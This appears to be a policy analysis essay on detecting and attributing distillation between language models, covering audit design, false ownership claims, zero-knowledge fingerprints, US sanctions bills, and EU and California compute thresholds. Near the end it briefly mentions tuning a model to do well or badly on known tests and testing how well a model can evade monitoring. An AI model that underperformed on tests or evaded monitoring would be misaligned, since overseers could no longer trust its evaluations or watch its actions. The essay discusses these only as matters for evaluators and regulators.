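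On a wider count of 1,654 dependencies, between 75% and 82% of each release's dependencies came from outside the organisation that made it. Only 28 of the 1,654 involved deriving one model's weights from another's, while 350 involved generating, filtering or otherwise processing training data. Many of the rest were datasets and benchmarks, so the total is not a count of distillations. It is also a minimum, because the system finds only what developers have made public. It would therefore find fewer dependencies for a secretive developer's model than for an open one, even if both had the same number.

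DR Tulu, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI, is an example of a hidden link. The main text of its paper says that OpenAI models generated the training data. An appendix mentions additional examples from ScholarQA, another of the institute's systems, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. A test for Claude's text in DR Tulu might therefore come back positive, and a developer who had read only the main text might sincerely deny that the model was trained on any. In several cases, Adhikesaven and colleagues found dependencies that the original developers had not known about, so a sincere denial is weaker evidence than it seems.

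SmolLM3's connection to Meta's Llama is even less direct. Llama rated mathematical web pages for their educational value, a second model learned to predict those ratings, and developers used the predictions to choose pages for the training data. A likelihood test would probably find little sign of this connection, since Llama did not write the pages. Yet Meta's licence for Llama 3 forbids using the model's outputs to improve other language models, and Adhikesaven and colleagues consider it an open question whether using the ratings this way counts.

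An auditor has to compromise when choosing comparison models. Models older than the teacher cannot have learned from it, but they are usually weaker, and weaker models tend to share fewer answers with a strong teacher. An innocent suspect could then stand out just because it is more capable. Recent models are closer in ability, but some may have learned from the teacher themselves, which would hide real distillation. Training new comparison models on documented data avoids both problems but is very expensive.

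Suitable comparison models are easier to find when testing for copied weights than when testing for distillation. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) sets its threshold using models known to be unrelated to the original, and these only need not to have inherited the original's weights. A comparison model for distillation must also not have been trained on text the teacher generated.

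Documentation can show which models are suitable for comparison. Olmo 3's developers took reasoning examples from an NVIDIA dataset but kept only those generated by DeepSeek and Qwen models without Llama's involvement. This makes Olmo 3 a better comparison in an audit for distillation from Llama than in one for distillation from DeepSeek.

Release dates provide another check, similar to Anand's use of new contest problems. A model that did not exist when the suspect finished training cannot have been its teacher, so the auditor can include several such models among the candidates. If the test identifies one of them as the teacher, something other than distillation from that model caused the match. For example, the later model might have learned from the suspect.

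### False claims of ownership

An accuser can also win a false claim by cheating. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) evaluated several well-known methods for image-recognition models in which an accuser supplies test inputs and a judge checks whether the suspect model responds to them as the accuser's model does. Under all of these methods, an accuser who chose the inputs dishonestly could win claims against independent models. One of the models targeted was behind a commercial Amazon service.

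A dated record does not prevent false claims. The accuser in the study registered the evidence before the suspect model existed and knew nothing about the model's design. *FIT-Print* (2025) also found that existing fingerprinting methods are vulnerable to false claims.

An honest accuser could also reach a wrong conclusion by happening to pick unsuitable texts. *SELF* reports that *REEF*, whose scores depend on the chosen texts, gave severe false positives when researchers compared Llama 2 with seven unrelated models on several sets of texts.

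Liu and colleagues say the judge should fix one threshold for all claims before receiving any. If the judge uses the highest score among known independent models, another independent model may score higher and be falsely accused. Using the lowest score among known copies lets a thief avoid detection by altering a copy slightly. Liu and colleagues consider an average over both groups the most sensible choice in practice, although it eliminates neither risk.

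A more basic safeguard is to take the choice of evidence away from the accuser. In *iSeal* (2025), the judge assigns the verification questions and the owner holds a secret needed to recognise the answers. With watermarks and canaries, a neutral party could draw the key or string at random, so the accuser cannot search for one that happens to support the accusation.

### A fair audit

Before the audit, the accuser should name the teacher and say whether the accusation concerns querying, training or the source of the model's abilities. The auditor then writes down the prompts, the earlier version, the comparison models, the threshold and any correction for multiple tests, and deposits a dated copy. The plan should also state what result would count in the suspect's favour. Testing the suspect and the comparison models under code names makes the auditor's small decisions less likely to favour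 either side.

The auditor has to know where the comparison models came from, and should include some that learned from likely third teachers. If no suitable models exist, the auditor can still report how unusual the suspect looks, but should not present the result as a false positive rate.

A neutral organisation should hold the watermark keys, the unreleased canaries and the relevant logs. A provider has good reason not to publish its logs, because they contain customers' conversations. The neutral organisation could still check how the provider linked accounts to the accused company. The provider could also regularly deposit a hash of its logs, which is a short code computed from them. Changing the logs would almost certainly change the code, so a matching hash would show that nobody had rewritten them since the deposit, but not that they were accurate to begin with.

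The accused developer should have a chance to produce training records, which might show a licence, a public dataset or a third model that explains the result. The neutral holder could search the training data for the teacher's canaries without showing it to a competitor.

The records need checking. The training-order test used for copied weights could help, because the suspect model's probabilities should correlate weakly with the recorded training order. It can confirm that the developer used the listed data, but not that the list is complete. Refusing to produce records is only weak evidence of distillation, since an innocent developer also has trade secrets to protect.

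### Proving a match without revealing it

Some evidence loses its value once it becomes public, and developers of closed models will not hand over their weights to settle a dispute. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way around both problems. Its fingerprint is a vector (a list of numbers) that describes how a model internally represents requests it refuses. The owner converts the vector into bits by generating random planes and recording which side of each the vector lies on.

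If the angle between two models' vectors is θ degrees, a random plane separates them with probability θ/180. Vectors 18 degrees apart would therefore differ in about 10% of their bits, and vectors at right angles in about half. Others can compare the bits without seeing either vector.

The owner also has to show that the bits came from its model. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. A setup program turns the whole calculation, from weights to bits, into a form suitable for such proofs and produces two keys. The owner creates the proof with the private key, and anyone can check it with the public key. The paper also describes a simpler arrangement in which a trusted third party holds the fingerprints and rules on disputes.

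*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes zkLLM, a system that can prove each step of a language model's computation without revealing the weights. An accused developer could in principle use it to prove how well its private model predicts the teacher's text. The proof would show that the calculation was correct, but not that the comparison models were suitable. The developer would also have to commit to particular weights and prove that its public service uses them, because otherwise it could submit a different model that was not distilled from the teacher.

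### Contracts, courts and sanctions

Which evidence matters depends on the legal claim. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* argues that copyright is poorly suited to distillation, because a distiller observes a model's outputs without copying its code or weights, and calls contract law "the real battleground". For a contract claim, the owner has to show who agreed to the terms of service and what they did with the answers. Logs can help show who agreed, and tests of the student model can help show how the answers were used. However, a company that bought transcripts from a vendor may never have agreed to the terms.

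Similar behaviour may help a patent claim even less. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, says the patent owner would probably have to prove the new model's internal design falls within the patent. It lists trade secrets and breach of confidence as the remaining options. No court appears to have ruled yet on how much weight a statistical test for distillation deserves.

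The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill introduced in April 2026, relies mainly on access records. It defines a model extraction attack as unauthorized querying of a closed model to train or improve another. Officials may infer that purpose from the volume, timing and coordination of the queries, their focus on particular skills, and how well they match another model's development timeline. The list of factors does not include similarity between the models, though it is not exhaustive. A developer that only collected the teacher model's text from the web seems to fall outside the definition. The bill also orders a study of the strengths and weaknesses of detection methods.

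Under the bill, officials could put the companies they identify on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them, and the president could freeze their property. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports sanctions, notes that the government bases such decisions on undisclosed and often classified evidence. That makes it hard for an accused company to point out a shared teacher or a mistaken account. The bill also requires reports to Congress, which would make some of the evidence public. A House committee advanced the bill on 22 April, and on 15 November Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

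## What uncertain attribution means for compute-based rules

Unlike the bills against distillation, rules based on computing power don't depend on who queried whose model. Some apply to any model whose training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) exceeds a threshold. Others limit the chips a developer can buy or rent. Distillation can make a model more capable while adding very little to its training compute. If officials can't tell whether a rival company distilled its model, they also can't tell which restrictions would have held it back.

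### Why laws count operations

Lawmakers in Europe and California wanted to put extra duties on the developers of the most capable models. But developers can measure a model's capabilities only after training it, whereas they have to plan its training compute in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but the most suitable criterion at present, partly because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number.

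| Law | Threshold, in operations | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Published information about the model and reports of critical safety incidents |

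A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can contest this by showing that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

### A billion tokens from a teacher

The usual estimate of training compute, which the Commission also gives, is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

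where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For each token, every weight takes about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens of a teacher's answers therefore takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ ≈ 4 × 10²⁰ operations

which is about 24,000 times below 10²⁵. Anthropic's largest accusation, of 151 million exchanges, might amount to 302 billion tokens. Training the same model on all of them would take about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, still some 80 times below the threshold.

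Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because a threshold low enough to cover the fine-tuning run would also cover almost every small language model. One of the Commission's examples, a language model with only 3.8 billion weights, took 7.5 × 10²² operations to train, almost 180 times as many as the fine-tuning run.

However, the factor of 24,000 leaves out the base model's pretraining. If its developer pretrained it on 15 trillion tokens, that took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, 15,000 times as many as the fine-tuning and almost two thirds of the EU threshold. Distillation avoided none of that computation. The teacher's text may have saved the distiller some of the later reinforcement learning and the experiments needed to make it work. So a leading model still takes a lot of compute to train, but distillation can make it more capable than its training compute suggests.

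### How the Commission counts the teacher

Under the Commission's guidelines, developers must count the operations used to generate synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples. A developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten has to count all 100. This rule makes little difference to distillation. A teacher that uses a trillion weights for each token would need about 2 × 10²¹ operations to generate a billion tokens, which is more than the student needs to learn from them but far less than pretraining requires. A distiller also could not calculate the figure without knowing the size of the closed model it was querying.

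Training the teacher takes far more compute, but the guidelines exclude that compute. They do count the compute used to train any weights that a developer reuses. The table shows the result for a teacher that took 10²⁶ operations to train. In the last two rows, the developer uses its own 70-billion-parameter base model.

| What the developer takes from the teacher | What it counts for the teacher | Its total |
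|---|---|---|
| Weights, as a starting point | The teacher's whole training | About 10²⁶ |
| A billion tokens of private answers | Only the generation of the answers | About 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| A billion tokens of answers from public web pages | Nothing | About 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

The Commission leaves public synthetic data out of the compute total because it "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". Auditors face the same difficulty, which the Commission sensibly avoids here. A developer accused of distillation could report almost the same compute total whether or not the accusation was true.

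A separate test decides whether a company that modifies someone else's model takes on duties of its own. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 70-billion-weight model, a third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or fine-tuning on five trillion tokens. A company that downloaded this model and trained it on a billion tokens of Claude's answers would use 1/5,000 of that compute.

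If the company can neither find out nor estimate how much compute was used to train the base model, and the base model is not a systemic-risk model, the limit drops to a third of 10²³ FLOP. The company would then reach the limit after training on about 79 billion tokens, a quarter of what the 151 million exchanges might contain. A large-scale distiller's duties could therefore depend on what someone else had disclosed about the base model.

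### Strong models below the thresholds

A model can be stronger than its compute suggests for reasons unrelated to a teacher. DeepSeek reports that its base model V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. Yet R1, which was built on V3, came within about three points of the best American model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by the American think tank SCSP. The threshold would have missed V3 whether good engineering or OpenAI's text in V3's web data explains the result.

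American models can fall below the higher threshold too. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. If California's method of counting gives similar totals, most of that year's Claude models fall below the state's threshold. Kaplan adds that outsiders have typically overestimated Claude's training compute.

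This problem extends beyond domestic law. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls the disclosure very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If a frontier model needs less compute than the agreements' designers assumed, a developer might train one on a cluster that nobody monitors. A reply in the same thread points out that the disclosure covers most of the models, not all, so Anthropic may have used more compute for its strongest models, such as Fable.

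The compute needed for a given capability also keeps falling, and researchers disagree about how fast. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that it falls by a factor of 6 each year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly factor of 16 to 60 for models released between 2023 and 2025, and cites an earlier estimate of 3 for pretraining alone. If the factor is r, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁵ after log 10 / log r years.

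| Yearly drop in compute needed | Time for a tenfold drop |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months |
| 6 times | 15 months |
| 16 times | 10 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

Distillation may account for some of the difference between these estimates. MIRI looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. A successful student would rank high by this measure because its teacher's compute isn't counted, and the method would then treat what the student learned from the teacher as algorithmic progress.

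OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies base common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. That measure would not catch distillation or reinforcement learning done after pretraining either. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

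### Controlling access or controlling chips

The best way for a government to slow a rival depends on how the rival's model got its abilities. If most of them came from a teacher model, controlling access to that teacher should have the largest effect. If the rival developed similar abilities independently, they came from its own chips, data and algorithms, and blocking accounts would inconvenience customers while doing little to slow the rival.

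A common argument is that distillation undermines export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to limit how much training Chinese companies can do, but a company that distils an American model benefits from training that someone else paid for. The US security agencies similarly said in September that distillation lowers the cost of research, computing and electricity (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). Anthropic argued in February that people who overlook distillation wrongly take fast Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed. It also said that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips.

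Nathan Lambert replies that Kimi K3's base model and the controls themselves matter more than distillation. The arithmetic supports him on the base model, since pretraining takes far more compute than fine-tuning and access to Claude doesn't provide the chips for it. But we can't tell from the arithmetic how much of K3's final ability came from each stage, because a small amount of compute used on very good data may improve a model more than a large amount used on web pages.

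If Kaplan's statement means that Anthropic itself reached the frontier with less compute than outsiders thought, a strong model from a company with few chips is weaker evidence of distillation. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Much of that research consists of experiments that improve later methods, and the Commission's guidelines leave those experiments out of a model's compute total. Algorithmic progress therefore weakens compute thresholds more than chip controls, which limit experiments as well as final training runs.

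### Estimates of distillation's contribution

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much distillation contributed to a leading Chinese model. EconoTimes notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified distillation's role in China's AI sector. SCSP, which supports stronger action against distillation, acknowledges that benchmarks alone cannot separate Chinese companies' own progress from gains due to distillation.

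SCSP's chart gives some reason to doubt that distillation was the main cause. On the Epoch index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then grew to about nine by November 2025. The agencies date the alleged campaigns to "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before that period and the gap widened during it. The dates are too rough to settle the question, and earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158.

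DeepSeek's paper on R1 contains a rare direct comparison of reinforcement learning and distillation. DeepSeek gave one copy of a Qwen base model with 32 billion weights a long course of reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned another on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The reinforcement-learning copy solved 47% of the problems from a mathematics competition, and the fine-tuned copy solved 72.6%. A mid-sized model can evidently gain more from a teacher's text than from its own reinforcement learning. But the student was much smaller than its teacher, so the result provides little evidence about a developer trying to match or overtake a teacher model. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

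One might also try to infer distillation from unusually low compute. Suppose a leading model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, by outside estimates, and three months later a rival reaches the same score with 5 × 10²⁴, a sixth as many. At Epoch AI's rate, ordinary progress over three months would cut the requirement by a factor of 6^0.25, or about 1.6. That leaves

6 / 1.6 ≈ 3.8

as the factor that distillation, better engineering or something else has to explain. If the outside estimate was three times too high, the factor falls to about 1.3, and hardly anything is left to explain. At the upper end of MIRI's range, ordinary progress would account for a factor of 2.8 instead of 1.6. An error in either input can create or remove the apparent evidence of a teacher.

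Recent events may provide a better test. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data, according to early results the company published in October. If the accused companies needed Claude's text, their next models should improve more slowly than before. The test is complicated because distillers can turn to other teacher models or buy transcripts. A new chip rule also took effect only weeks later, so either the safeguards or the rule could cause a slowdown in 2027.

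### Chip rules, sanctions and countermeasures

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule on remote GPU access took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Chinese developers had used data centres abroad to run Nvidia chips without importing them. Officials don't have to show that a customer distilled a model.

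*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times (2026), cites unnamed sources saying that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Moonshot has an interest in making the rule look harmful, but if the forecast is right, Moonshot's own compute seriously constrains its progress, whatever it took from Claude.

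Sanctions for distillation require officials to identify the distiller. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0. Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim introduced a stricter counterpart, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, on 5 August 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. Their bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to determine which foreign companies had carried out "model extraction attacks". Officials would have to add those companies to the Entity List within 210 days. The president would also have to freeze the companies' property in the United States, unless they receive a waiver in the national interest.

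The U.S. Senate bill lets officials infer a company's purpose from the same patterns of access as the House bill. They would not have to show that any model improved as a result, which is the hardest claim about ability to prove. Both bills order a study of detection methods, but the Senate bill's study would not be due to Congress until the 210-day deadline for the listings. The public list of offenders could not include a model owner's confidential information without the owner's permission, so a listed company might not see the evidence against it. Companies can already request removal from the Entity List, but the bill adds no procedure for contesting the finding itself.

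A fall in a company's performance after it was put on the Entity List would not confirm the accusation of distillation. Listing cuts a company's access to American chips, which would probably slow it down even if it had never distilled anything.

Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, considers the House bill a strong starting point but wants its wording narrowed so that it does not discourage legitimate research. Another bipartisan bill would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on countering distillation, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Such guidance could help providers protect themselves without anyone having to decide which existing models were distilled from others.

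A wrong accusation could have consequences beyond the accused company. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Martindale also thinks that providers may be able to stop direct extraction fairly easily, but that it is much harder to stop someone from buying other people's conversations with a model.

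### Rules that don't depend on a model's origin

The measures differ in what officials have to establish before they can act.

| Measure | What officials have to establish | Need to prove distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions under the Senate bill | Unauthorized extraction for use in another model | Querying and purpose, but not the effect on a student |
| US rule on remote use of chips | Who uses the data centre's computing power | No |
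| EU and California thresholds | The model's training compute | No |
| EU designation below 10²⁵ | The model's capabilities or impact | No |
| EU summary of training data | Whether the developer published an adequate summary | No |

A capability test directly addresses concerns about what a model can do. A model that can help someone attack a power grid is equally dangerous whether it learned the skill from Claude or from practice. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft US Senate bill that follows this approach. The bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Anthropic proposes combining tests of finished models with other measures, such as how well a model can evade monitoring, and letting independent evaluators see companies' internal processes.

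Capability tests have disadvantages that compute thresholds were meant to avoid. Regulators get the results only after training, and a developer can tune a model to do well or badly on a known test. A distilled model may also match its teacher on popular benchmarks but do worse elsewhere. The EU's standard also changes over time, because it defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Compute thresholds can still help regulators decide which models to test first, as long as regulators don't treat low compute as proof of safety. They could also test low-compute models that perform unusually well, without having to establish the reason.

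Governments can also track a rival country's progress without knowing how it was achieved. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) describes a package of four bills whose aims include monitoring China's AI capabilities and tightening export controls.

Disclosure is the one measure in the table that could also help settle attribution. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models on the EU market have had to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data* (2025). The template has a section for developers to identify the general-purpose models that produced their synthetic data. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines do not exempt open-source developers, so the rule also covers the several accused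 companies that release their models' weights.

A developer that secretly distilled Claude is unlikely to say so in the summary. But an honest developer could use it to disclose a permitted teacher or a public dataset before anyone accuses it, and auditors could use such summaries to choose comparison models. A false summary would also give the Commission grounds to act that do not depend on Anthropic's terms of service, though the Commission would need the developer's training records or one of the tests that auditors already use to prove the summary false.
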